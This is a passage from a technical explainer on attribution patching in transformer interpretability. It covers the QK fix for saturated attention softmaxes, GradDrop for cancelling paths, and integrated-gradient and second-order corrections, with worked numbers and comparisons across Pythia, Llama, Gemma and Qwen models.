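The other weights all change by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The new value $w'$ therefore determines the whole new set of weights. Writing $\bar g_t = \sum_i w_{ti}\, g_{ti}$ for the average gradient under the clean weights, the inner sum in the key formula simplifies to

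$$\frac{w' - w}{1 - w}\,\big(g_{tj} - \bar g_t\big).$$

The average $\bar g_t$ is the same for every key, so the analyst computes it once per query. Each query-key pair then needs only a few operations, and a 1,024-token prompt has about 525,000 pairs per head. To get the score changes, the analyst multiplies the clean queries by the contrast keys in a single matrix product and subtracts the clean scores.

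Each entry in a row of that matrix product belongs to a separate patch in which only that one score changes. Applying the softmax to the whole row would incorrectly give the weights after patching every key at once.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Plain attribution patching takes about as much as four, so the corrected version takes less than six. Verification uses one forward pass per patched node, so the correction saves compute overall if it shortens the list of nodes to verify by at least two.

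### The size of the correction

For a single query, plain attribution patching and the QK fix differ only in how they treat the change in score. The plain estimate of a key's contribution is $w c\,(g_{tj} - \bar g_t)$. Substituting the formula for $w'$ shows that the fix multiplies this by

$$\frac{e^{c} - 1}{c\,(1 - w + w e^{c})}.$$

| Clean weight | Change in score | New weight | Correction factor |
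|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +3 | 0.02 | 6.2 |
| 0.001 | +8 | 0.75 | 94 |
| 0.3 | +1 | 0.54 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | +8 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.9975 | −8 | 0.12 | 44 |

The first two rows show that a key with a tiny clean weight $w$ needs a large increase in score before it receives much attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a paper on interventions that replace a learned part of a model's internal state, gives the threshold as about $\log(1/w)$. For a weight of 0.001, the threshold is 6.9, so raising the score by 3 increases the weight only to 0.02, while raising it by 8 increases the weight to 0.75.

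The correction factor is always positive, so it preserves the sign of each query's contribution, but it varies between queries and can therefore reverse the sign of their total. Suppose a key affects queries at two later positions, with plain estimates of +0.02 and −0.10 and correction factors of 44 and 0.25. The corrected contributions are +0.88 and −0.025, so the key's total changes from −0.08 to +0.855.

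### Rounding and memory

A direct implementation of the formula for $w'$ can fail for strongly saturated weights, the ones that most need correcting. At a score gap of 20, the weight is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the formula then returns 1 whatever the patch does. For example, a patch that lowers the gap to −5 should reduce the weight to 0.007, but the computed weight would stay at 1.

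Kramár and colleagues avoid this by working with the log odds of the weight, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. Patching the key adds exactly $c$ to the log odds, and the logistic sigmoid converts the result back into a weight. For the position with the largest weight, they compute the log odds from the attention scores, because $1-w$ may already have rounded to zero. They also use separate expressions for rising and falling weights to prevent numerical overflow.

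Starting from weights stored at lower precision makes the problem worse. *Attn-QAT* (2026), a paper on training models with 4-bit attention, points out that standard implementations run the softmax in 32-bit precision. But if the code then saves the weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a gap of only about 6.2 is enough to round a weight to 1. Saving the scores, or recomputing them from the queries and keys, is safer.

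Many models never store the attention weights. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a widely used fast implementation of attention that processes the prompt in blocks and keeps only the output and a few statistics for each softmax. This implementation recomputes the weights block by block during the backward pass, so an analyst who wants the gradient on the attention weights has no stored tensor to take it from.

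The simplest solution is to use an ordinary attention implementation for these runs, which requires memory for a $T \times T$ matrix per head. Alternatively, the analyst can avoid storing the weights by using $G_t$, the gradient on the head's output. The query correction then takes one more call to the fast implementation, with contrast queries and clean keys and values, followed by a dot product with $G_t$. The key correction still needs individual weights, but the analyst can compute them in blocks and discard each block after adding up its contributions.

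### What remains approximate

After the QK fix, the gradient still approximates everything downstream of the attention weights. Patching a query changes one head's output at one position. The fix accounts for that change exactly, so the remaining error is the same kind as for a head-output node. This error can still be large if a later attention softmax is saturated.

A patched key can change the head's output at many positions. The estimate adds up the effects of these changes as if they were independent, although later layers may combine them. Suppose two later positions carry the same information to the end of the prompt, and either one is enough. Disrupting one position alone has no effect, but patching the key disrupts both and lowers the score by 3. Even exact estimates for each position would sum to zero. The QK fix can't correct this false negative, because the error doesn't come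 from the softmax it recomputes.

Other nodes get no correction, even when their effect depends on later attention weights. How much this matters depends on the intervention. When *Whose Effect Is It?* patched a whole internal state while holding the attention weights fixed, 90% of the effect remained, so most of that effect didn't depend on changes in attention.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the downstream network and describe fixes like this one as structurally incomplete. But their main test of a local correction is weak evidence against the QK fix. They added a term based on the second derivative of a neuron's own activation function, which made the estimates worse than no correction did. The QK fix evaluates the softmax at the patched scores, however far they are from the clean ones, rather than extrapolating from a derivative of the softmax.

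### When several heads share a key

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. The correction for a query stays the same, except that it uses the clean keys from the head's group. For a key, the analyst must choose which of two interventions to estimate.

Patching the shared key changes the scores of every head in the group. The corrected estimate is then a sum over heads as well as positions, because each head has its own queries, weights and gradients. The alternative is to patch the key for one head and leave it clean for the others. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, does this with exact patches. In the model it examines, four heads share each set of keys. To patch the image keys for one head, the study recomputes that head's attention scores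 with keys from the other prompt and leaves the other three heads' keys unchanged.

The two interventions can lead to different conclusions about the same key. Suppose the estimates for four heads sharing a key are +1.0, +0.5, −0.8 and −0.6. Their sum, which is the estimate for the shared key, is only +0.1, although the key has a larger estimated effect through each head. The separate estimates are useful for studying a particular head, while the sum gives the estimated effect of the activation the model computes.

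Software can determine this choice without the analyst noticing. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) explains that TransformerLens, an open-source library for such experiments, makes a separate copy of the key and value weights for each head. A patch to one copy therefore changes only one head. That paper patches head outputs, which heads don't share, so this choice doesn't arise.

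### Evidence from the Pythia models

The clearest evidence for the QK fix comes from the rank plots for Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. Kramár and colleagues plotted results for plain attribution patching, for attribution patching with the QK fix, and for the QK fix and GradDrop together. The QK fix removed a large share of the false negatives, and they attribute most of the improvement on this prompt pair to it and less to GradDrop.

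The fix leaves the estimates for values and head outputs unchanged, so it can directly repair false negatives only at queries and keys. A value or head output can still change rank when queries and keys move past it in the ranking. The plots come from one prompt pair and show only ranks. Kramár and colleagues say they did not test how closely the sizes of the estimates match the true effects.

They instead used an IOI pair to measure how much compute it takes to find the top attention nodes. The clean prompt was "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the contrast prompt replaced the second "Michael" with "Ashley". Such a pair is suitable for testing the query correction because the choice between the two opening names depends only on the query.

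The AtP* paper plots the cost of verified recall for plain attribution patching, for attribution patching with the QK fix, and for AtP*, which combines the QK fix with GradDrop. It reports that AtP* improves significantly on plain attribution patching. It shows the QK fix's separate effect on this cost only as a curve, without giving a percentage or a number of passes saved. On the paper's overall cost measure, AtP* looked worse than the QK fix alone because GradDrop needs many extra backward passes before verification can begin.

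Both pairs were favourable cases, because Kramár and colleagues chose them expecting a fairly distinct mechanism behind each answer. As a harder test, they paired two unrelated fragments of ordinary text, one about worries over a festival and the other about rules and regulations. Patching between such prompts changes many things at once, but attribution patching was only somewhat less effective, with or without the corrections. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on a carefully matched contrast prompt, although the evidence is again from a single pair.

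They recommend including the QK fix whenever the nodes are queries and keys, for single prompt pairs and for averages over many prompts. The fix takes little extra compute, so this is reasonable even if the benefit varies.

### Newer models

These results are from 2024 and cover Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues thought the results would probably carry over to other model families but could not rule out different behaviour, especially in much larger models or ones with a different architecture.

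Two comparisons from 2026 use newer models, but neither tests the QK fix. Zhang and Wang studied attention heads in models including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but left out AtP* because it works at a different level of detail. Zhang and colleagues ran AtP* on Gemma-2-9B, but only to rank MLP neurons. The QK fix doesn't change a neuron's estimate, so their results can't show whether the fix finds missed queries and keys in that model.

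The key patches in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* recompute attention scores in the same way as the QK fix, but then rerun the rest of the model instead of using a gradient. The study applied each attention patch to all 1,152 heads, one at a time. Exact patching is practical with so few nodes, and it also removes the downstream error. The gradient version becomes more useful when each token position needs its own estimate, since 1,152 heads on a 1,000-token prompt have more than a million queries.

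## Finding components whose effects cancel

The QK fix doesn't change the estimates for neurons. Some neurons with large patching effects still get estimates near zero, even when the node is the post-activation value. Kramár and colleagues attribute these false negatives to cancellation. A node affects the score along several routes, and if the effects along those routes have opposite signs, a modest error in estimating one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero.

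A neuron's output stays in the residual stream until the logits, so it moves the score directly. Later attention and MLP layers also read that output, and the resulting changes in what they write move the score too. The patching effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects:

$$I(n) = I^{\text{direct}}(n) + I^{\text{indirect}}(n)$$

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect by swapping its output in the residual stream just before the final normalization, where the change can't affect any later layer. Subtracting this from the total effect gives the indirect effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures the downstream response by ablating a layer (removing or replacing its output) and summing the changes in each later layer's direct effect.

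### A small error in a large effect

Suppose patching a neuron has a direct effect of −1.00 and an indirect effect of +0.90, so the total effect is −0.10. The gradient usually gets the direct effect almost right, because only the final normalization and perhaps the final softmax lie between the neuron and the score. It estimates the indirect effect less reliably, because that effect also passes through later attention softmaxes and GELUs. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true value.

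| Error in the indirect estimate | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total (true value −0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | +0.81 | −0.19 |
| None | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| +10% | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| +20% | +1.08 | +0.08 |

Since the indirect effect is nine times the size of the total, any percentage error in it becomes nine times as large when measured as a percentage of the total. The estimated total can therefore be too small, too large or of the wrong sign. Cancellation does not always cause a false negative, because only an estimate that is too small hides the node.

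Cancellation also does no harm if the gradient estimates both parts correctly, because the total and the estimate are then both small. A serious false negative requires a total that is large compared with other nodes' effects, so the direct and indirect effects must be even larger.

### Why later layers oppose earlier ones

Some components consistently counteract earlier ones. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, cite a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If a patch removes an earlier component's support for that token, the head suppresses the token less, which offsets part of the lost support.

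Their own experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the task of classifying statements as true or false. In each model, they moved one or two important neurons gradually from their clean values to their contrast values and measured how the contributions of later units (neurons and other fixed directions in the weights) changed. Of the 81 units that the important neurons could influence, 68 responded with a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the earlier neurons and 16 reinforced them.

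The responses were close to linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each unit at three points and used it to predict the contributions at two points in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Unlike the nonlinear compensation by later heads on IOI, opposition of this kind is already present in the clean run, so a gradient taken there includes it. These are the conditions for cancellation, where the gradient roughly captures both large effects but can miss their small difference.

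These results make opposing effects plausible but do not show how often they nearly cancel. The study selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 does not apply to components in general. The effects also cancelled only partly, since setting the important neurons to their contrast values still removed 53% to 57% of the models' margin between the right and wrong answers.

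### Removing the gradient through one layer at a time

GradDrop, the correction that Kramár and colleagues propose, estimates each node's effect repeatedly, each time leaving out the routes through one layer. For a model with $L$ layers, the procedure is:

1. Run the clean and contrast prompts forward once and store the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$ and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. The gradient still flows around the layer along the residual stream.
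3. Multiply the new gradients by the activation differences to get an estimate $\hat I_\ell(n)$ for every node.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, average the absolute values of each node's estimates, and multiply by $L/(L-1)$.

For one prompt pair, the result is

$$\hat c_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{L}{L-1}\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big| = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|$$

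Setting the gradient to zero has the same effect on the estimate as holding the layer's output at its clean value. The patch then can't change that output, so the estimate no longer includes the layer's cancelling effect.

An appendix to the AtP* paper explains this in terms of paths. Each path from a node to the score passes through some set $s$ of later layers and skips the others. The direct path has an empty set. The ordinary estimate is the sum of the estimates for all these paths, and dropping a later layer removes the paths that pass through it:

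$$\hat I(n) = \sum_{s} \hat I^{\,s}(n), \qquad \hat I_\ell(n) = \sum_{s \,\not\ni\, \ell} \hat I^{\,s}(n)$$

Suppose the neuron in the example is in layer 10 of a 36-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 25. The 36 backward passes then give these estimates:

| Layer dropped | Number of passes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 25 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Layer 10, the neuron's own | 1 | 0 |
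| Any other layer | 34 | −0.01 |

The absolute values sum to 1.34, and dividing by 35 gives a score of 0.038. This is nearly four times the ordinary estimate of 0.01, but well below the true effect of 0.10. In a 12-layer model, the same effects would give a score of 0.10, because fewer small estimates dilute the large one. The match with the true effect is a coincidence. GradDrop scores are useful for ranking nodes, but an analyst who needs the size of an effect should patch the node.

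The factor $L/(L-1)$ compensates for the pass that drops the node's own layer. A neuron can reach the residual stream only through its layer's output, so its estimate in that pass is always zero. If the neuron has only a direct effect, the other $L-1$ passes all give the ordinary estimate, so the plain average would be $(L-1)/L$ times that estimate.

### Effects on other nodes

GradDrop limits the risk of missing some important nodes while recovering others, because most nodes depend on only a few later layers, and dropping any other later layer leaves the estimate almost unchanged. If $k$ later layers matter for a node in a model with $L$ layers, its score is at least $(L-k-1)/(L-1)$ times the ordinary estimate. With 36 layers, five of which matter, this lower limit is 86%.

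GradDrop can also raise scores too much. If a direct effect of −1.00 and an indirect effect of +1.00 cancel exactly, the true patching effect is zero, but GradDrop still gives the neuron a score of about 0.03 in the 36-layer example. Patching the neuron would expose this false positive. Kramár and colleagues see a possible advantage in this behavior, because patching can understate a component's importance when later layers compensate for its loss. For each layer, GradDrop includes an estimate that leaves out that layer's compensation. They think GradDrop is generally unlikely to more than triple a score, since that would take a great deal of cancellation.

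GradDrop can't separate paths that pass through exactly the same layers. Suppose a neuron affects the score only through two heads in layer 25, with opposite effects. Dropping layer 25 removes both effects, while dropping any other later layer leaves both in place. No pass isolates either effect, so the neuron's attribution remains small.

### The neurons that GradDrop recovered

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. The largest false negatives moved much closer to their true ranks.

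To check whether cancellation had caused these errors, they calculated the direct-effect ratio, the absolute direct effect divided by the absolute total effect. In the worked example it is 1.00/0.10 = 10. A ratio above 1 means the indirect effect has the opposite sign to the direct effect. Three of the most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 across all nodes and 0.77 across nodes with a direct effect.

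The ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 fit the explanation well. If the direct estimate is exact, an error of roughly 16% to 23% in the indirect estimate is enough to reduce the first neuron's estimated total to zero. For the second neuron, an error of 8% or 9% is enough. The exact figure depends on whether the total has the same sign as the direct effect. The typical neuron with a direct effect is much less sensitive to such errors.

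The third neuron, with a ratio of 0, has no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects cannot cancel. This is normal for a neuron before the final token position, because the model's prediction uses only the residual stream at the final position. Such a neuron can influence the prediction only if a later attention head moves its information there.

Two indirect paths can still cancel. Suppose a neuron in the 36-layer model has an effect of −1.00 through layer 20 and +0.90 through layer 25, and the gradient overestimates the second by 10%. The ordinary estimate is again −0.01. Dropping layer 20 gives +0.99, dropping layer 25 gives −1.00, and the GradDrop score is 0.066. The score must average absolute values, because with signed values these two large estimates would almost cancel and the score would fall back to about 0.01.

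This is a plausible explanation for the third neuron, but the neuron's ratio is not evidence for it, because most nodes have a ratio of 0 whether or not their paths cancel. A direct test would be to patch the neuron while holding one later layer at its clean output, then repeat this for other layers. Large effects of opposite sign would confirm that indirect paths cancel. The ratios support cancellation between direct and indirect effects for two neurons on one prompt pair. The path analysis shows that GradDrop can also help when both opposing effects are indirect.

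The direct-effect ratio is also a poor screening tool. The direct effect is easy to compute, but measuring the total effect requires patching the node, which already shows whether the node's estimate was wrong. Ranking nodes by direct effect alone would miss every node before the final position.

### When the extra passes pay

GradDrop needs no new forward passes, but it adds $L$ backward passes. Reusing gradients reduces this to $(L+1)/2$. Dropping layer $\ell$ doesn't change the gradients above it, so only the computation from layer $\ell$ downwards needs repeating, which is about half the model on average.

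Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so even with the reduction, GradDrop adds 18.5 backward passes, equivalent to about 37 forward passes, to the roughly four that ordinary attribution patching takes. If the ranking were perfect, finding and verifying the most important node would take about 42 forward passes with GradDrop and 5 without it. For the top 1,000 nodes, the totals would be about 1,041 and 1,004, a difference of less than 4%.

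The overall measure of compute weights the first few nodes heavily, so AtP* looked worse on it than the QK fix alone. Plots of compute against the number of nodes found showed that GradDrop still helped avoid false negatives.

Finding a single large false negative can easily justify GradDrop's extra passes. Pythia-12B has about 737,000 neurons at each token position, and if GradDrop moves an important one from rank 20,000 to rank 500, it saves 19,500 verification patches. The extra passes help little if the analyst wants only a handful of strong candidates or if the ordinary ranking has no large false negatives. Analysts can't know in advance whether the ranking has such errors, so GradDrop is partly a way to guard against them.

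Kramár and colleagues report that GradDrop consistently reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged. They recommend it for single prompt pairs but not for averages over many prompts, where its benefit shrinks because cancellation often depends on the particular pair.

### Telling cancellation from saturation

Softmax saturation and cancellation both produce a small estimate for a node with a large patching effect, but they need different corrections. Every path from a query or key goes through the head's own softmax, so saturation there makes every path's estimate too small, and dropping later layers does not help. With cancellation, some paths have large estimates, but the sum over all paths is small.

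| | Softmax saturation | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes at risk | Queries and keys | Any node with opposing paths, including post-activation neurons |
| Estimates for separate paths | All too small | Some large, with opposite signs |
| Estimates with one layer dropped | All small | Usually at least one is large |
| Correction | QK fix | GradDrop |

For a query or key, an analyst can also check how much the patch changes the attention weights. A large change in the weights alongside a tiny ordinary estimate suggests saturation. If the estimate stays tiny after the QK fix but becomes large when one layer is dropped, cancellation is the more likely cause.

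Because both problems can affect the same query or key, AtP* applies the QK fix in every GradDrop pass. The recomputed attention weights are the same in each pass, so only their gradients need updating.

If a post-activation neuron has a large patching effect but a small estimate in every GradDrop pass, neither correction will recover it. Its opposing paths may go through the same layers, or its effect may depend on a saturated softmax downstream.

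## Correcting for the rest of the network: integrated gradients and second-order terms

A neuron's estimated effect can stay too small after both the QK fix and GradDrop if the effect passes through a saturated softmax several layers later. The gradient at the clean value describes how the score responds to small changes, but the patch makes a large one. Integrated gradients (IG) corrects for this by taking the gradient at several points between the clean and contrast values, while the second-order correction adds a curvature term computed at the clean value. Both treat everything after the node as a single function, so an analyst can apply them to any node without knowing which nonlinear step causes the error.

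### Integrated gradients for one node

Suppose the analyst moves a node gradually from $a$ to $a+\delta$, passing through $a+t\delta$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and the rest of the model keeps running on the clean prompt. At each point, the score changes at the rate $\nabla F(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta$. Adding up this rate over the whole path gives the exact patching effect:

$$F(a+\delta)-F(a)=\int_0^1 \nabla F(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

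Attribution patching assumes that the rate at $t=0$ holds all the way. IG replaces the integral with an average over $S$ points, for example the midpoints of $S$ equal steps:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla F\!\left(a+\tfrac{s-1/2}{S}\,\delta\right)\cdot\delta$$

In the earlier example, a patch lowers the score gap between two keys from 6 to −2. The attention weight on key 1 changes by −0.878, but the gradient estimate is −0.020. Attention scores are linear in the query, so the gap falls evenly from 6 to −2 along the straight path between the two queries. Integrated gradients with four steps uses the slope of the attention weight at the midpoints, where the gaps are 5, 3, 1 and −1 and the slopes are 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Multiplying each slope by the step of −2 and adding the results gives −0.890, within 1.4% of the true change.

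*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses IG because an activation with zero gradient on one prompt otherwise gets no attribution, even if its gradient on the other prompt is large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, reports a more extreme failure, in which gradient estimates at convergence were negatively correlated with the measured patching effects. It uses IG on whole components instead.

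Integrated gradients (IG) takes a lot of compute because each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass with the node set to an intermediate value, and the path is different for every node. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task, which they call infeasible. A forward and backward pass together take about as much compute as three forward passes, so ten-point IG takes the equivalent of about thirty forward passes per node, while patching the node gives the exact answer in one. Running IG on one node at a time can show where along the path the effect arises, but it makes no sense as a way to save compute over patching.

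### Different quantities under the same name

IG originally attributed a network's output to its inputs, and researchers have extended it to internal nodes in several ways that don't give the same numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) distinguishes versions that interpolate the node itself from conductance, which interpolates the input and counts only the part of the gradient that flows through the node. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) attributes to neurons in the second way. If the whole input moves along the path, the attribution to a neuron with value $h_j$ is

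$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\;dt$$

Conductance moves all the neurons at the same time, so it measures each neuron's share of the total change in the output. This share can differ greatly from the patching effect. Suppose the score is $A+B-AB$ and both nodes go from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the contrast prompt. Either node alone keeps the score at 1, so patching one has no effect, and IG along that node's own path also gives zero. When both nodes move together, conductance gives each of them −0.5, which adds up to the total change of −1. Conductance is useful for dividing up that change, but approximating patching requires the version of IG that moves one node and holds the others at their clean values.

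IG takes little compute when the path covers only a small part of the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses it to divide one attention weight among the contributions that make up the attention scores. The path starts with all scores at zero, where attention is uniform, and ends at the actual scores. At each of 64 steps, the method applies the first-order softmax formula with the attention weights at that point. It needs no passes through the model because the softmax is the only nonlinear function on the path.

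### The second-order term

The second-order correction approximates the same integral from a single point. It assumes that the rate of change itself changes steadily along the path. At the clean value, the score changes at the rate $\nabla F(a)\cdot\delta$, and this rate changes at the rate $\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. Integrating gives

$$\int_0^1\big(\nabla F(a)\cdot\delta + t\,\delta^\top H\delta\big)\,dt=\nabla F(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

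Attribution patching drops two terms from the Taylor expansion, and the added term is the first of them. The corrected estimate is exact when the score is a quadratic function of the node, because a quadratic has no terms above second order.

An activation with 4,096 entries has a Hessian with almost 17 million, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$, the Hessian-vector product (HVP). The analyst can compute this without building the matrix:

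1. Run the model forward, then run a backward pass that keeps the record of its own operations, so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply the gradient by $\delta$ and sum the entries. The result is the ordinary estimate.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation, holding $\delta$ fixed. This second backward pass gives $H\delta$.
4. Multiply $H\delta$ by $\delta$, sum, halve the result and add it to the ordinary estimate.

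On the models that Zhang and Wang timed, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

In the two-key example, one second-order step changes the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098, which is still about nine times too small. At a gap of 6, the weight is close to $1-e^{-\text{gap}}$, so its slope and curvature are both only about 0.0025 in size, because just 0.25% of the attention is on the other key. Most of the drop happens far from this point. At a gap of 3 the weight is still 0.953, and about 95% of the total change remains. A function that levelled off at 0.95 could have almost the same slope and curvature at 6, so we can't tell from these two values whether the drop exists.

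Higher derivatives don't solve the problem. Adding the third, fourth and fifth terms of the Taylor series in turn gives estimates of −0.306, −0.712 and −1.336, which pass the true value and then move further from it. Around a gap of 6, the series for the logistic sigmoid converges only for steps shorter than $\sqrt{6^2+\pi^2}\approx 6.8$, and the step in this patch is 8.

The estimate is even worse for a neuron that switches on. When the pre-activation goes from −3 to 2, GELU's output rises by 1.96, but the gradient estimate is −0.06. GELU also curves downwards at −3, so adding the second-order term changes the estimate to −0.45, which is further from the true value.

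### Taking several steps

Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and computes a new gradient and HVP at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{MS}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla F(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\tfrac{k-1}{K}\delta$$

If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the path, the error is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of steps cuts this bound to a quarter. The bound is often too loose to be useful for a large patch. The sigmoid's third derivative is at most 0.125 in absolute value, so the bound for a single step of size 8 is 10.7, even though the weight can't change by more than 1. The true value of $L_3$ also isn't available in practice. Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path, and the resulting bound held for 82% of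 head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

The table shows each method's result for several changes in the score gap. The last column is Zhang and Wang's reliability score $\tilde R$, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient estimate.

| Score gap | True change | Gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Four midpoint gradients | $\tilde R$ |
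|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.098 | −0.920 | −0.890 | 4.0 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | +3.399 | +0.907 | +0.890 | 3.0 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 | +2.000 | +0.524 | +0.499 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | +0.002 | +0.010 | −0.010 | +0.002 | +0.002 | 2.0 |
| 2 to 1 | −0.150 | −0.105 | −0.145 | −0.150 | −0.150 | 0.4 |

One second-order step works well for the small patch in the last row. In the second row, it turns a good estimate into one almost four times too large, because the sigmoid curves upwards at −2 and the correction applies that curvature to the whole patch.

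Both multi-point methods do well in every row, but five second-order steps take ten backward passes, while four midpoint gradients take only four. With ten midpoint gradients, the estimate for the first row would be −0.881. For a smooth function and small steps, the leading error of midpoint IG is one sixteenth that of multi-step HVP at the same number of backward passes. This advantage depends on using midpoints, since an average of gradients at the start of each step converges much more slowly.

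### The reliability score

The second-order term also serves as a warning that the gradient estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang define

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla F(a)\cdot\delta|}$$

A value well below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the neglected curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. Zhang and Wang divide by the estimate because dividing by the true effect would require patching. If the estimate is zero, they set the score to infinity, so the node is always flagged.

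The saturated query gets a score of 4.0, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The score can therefore identify a false negative even when the correction based on the same term fails. It could also flag a node whose paths cancel, because a small total makes the denominator small. But it doesn't measure how much is missing. The harmless change from 6 to 10 and the accurately estimated change from −2 to 6 also get high scores. The change from 0 to 8 gets a score of zero because the sigmoid has no curvature at its steepest point, even though the estimate is four times too large.

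These limitations show in the score's measured accuracy. On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. As a test for errors above 50%, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. Leaving out the quarter of components with the smallest patches, or the quarter with the smallest true effects, raised the area above 0.97 in every model tested. The score is therefore weak mostly on nodes that change little or have little effect, which is reassuring, although an analyst can sort nodes by true effect only after patching them.

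Zhang and Wang propose scoring all components and correcting only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 and IOI, they report 97% of the full correction's benefit with 28% of its compute. That figure seems to exclude the compute needed for the scores. The score contains the same HVP as the one-step correction, so once the analyst has the score, the correction requires no extra compute. Flagging can save compute only if the next step is more compute-intensive, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

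### One product for many nodes

The amount of computation needed for the second-order correction depends on whether one Hessian-vector product (HVP) can be used for many nodes. In their main comparison, Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head per prompt. In an appendix, they describe a computation that covers all heads in two backward passes per prompt and then extracts each head's part of the result.

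These two computations give different numbers. With $\delta$ covering all nodes at once, the part belonging to node $i$ is

$$\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i=\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The first term is the correction for patching node $i$ alone. The sum contains its interactions with every other node, which don't occur when the others stay at their clean values. Suppose the score is the product of two nodes that both go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, and the correction for doing so is zero. Including the interaction gives each node a correction of 0.5.

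The interactions can be much larger than a node's own curvature, which is the term the analyst wants. Zhang and colleagues, in a later paper that shares both authors, measured this for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI by dividing the root sum of squares of each head's interactions by its own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 with 32 heads to 77 with all 1,152. Giving each node a random sign makes the interactions average out over repeated products, but at a ratio of 77 it would take about 6,000 products to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Computing the 1,152 isolated products would take less compute.

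It is unclear which version produced Zhang and Wang's results for larger models. They report running times of 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for 50 to 200 prompts, which fits computing a separate product for each head better than running two backward passes per prompt, unless the times include the exact patches used for comparison.

If each node needs its own HVP, patching is usually the better choice. Zhang and colleagues found that one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches on Qwen3-8B, although they ran the patches in batches and the HVPs one by one. On IOI, they also corrected 256 selected MLP neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which took 169 seconds with five-step HVP and 147 seconds with eight-point IG. Exactly patching all 14,336 neurons in that layer took 125 seconds. One-step HVP took 19 seconds and lowered the relative error over all neurons from 1.47% to 1.32%, whereas patching the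 neurons with the largest estimates lowered it to 1.29% in 2.6 seconds.

### Measured error on fourteen model-task pairs

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the top-5 relative error, in percent, for each combination of model and task. The methods in the last two columns each use ten backward passes per head.

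| Task | Model | Gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
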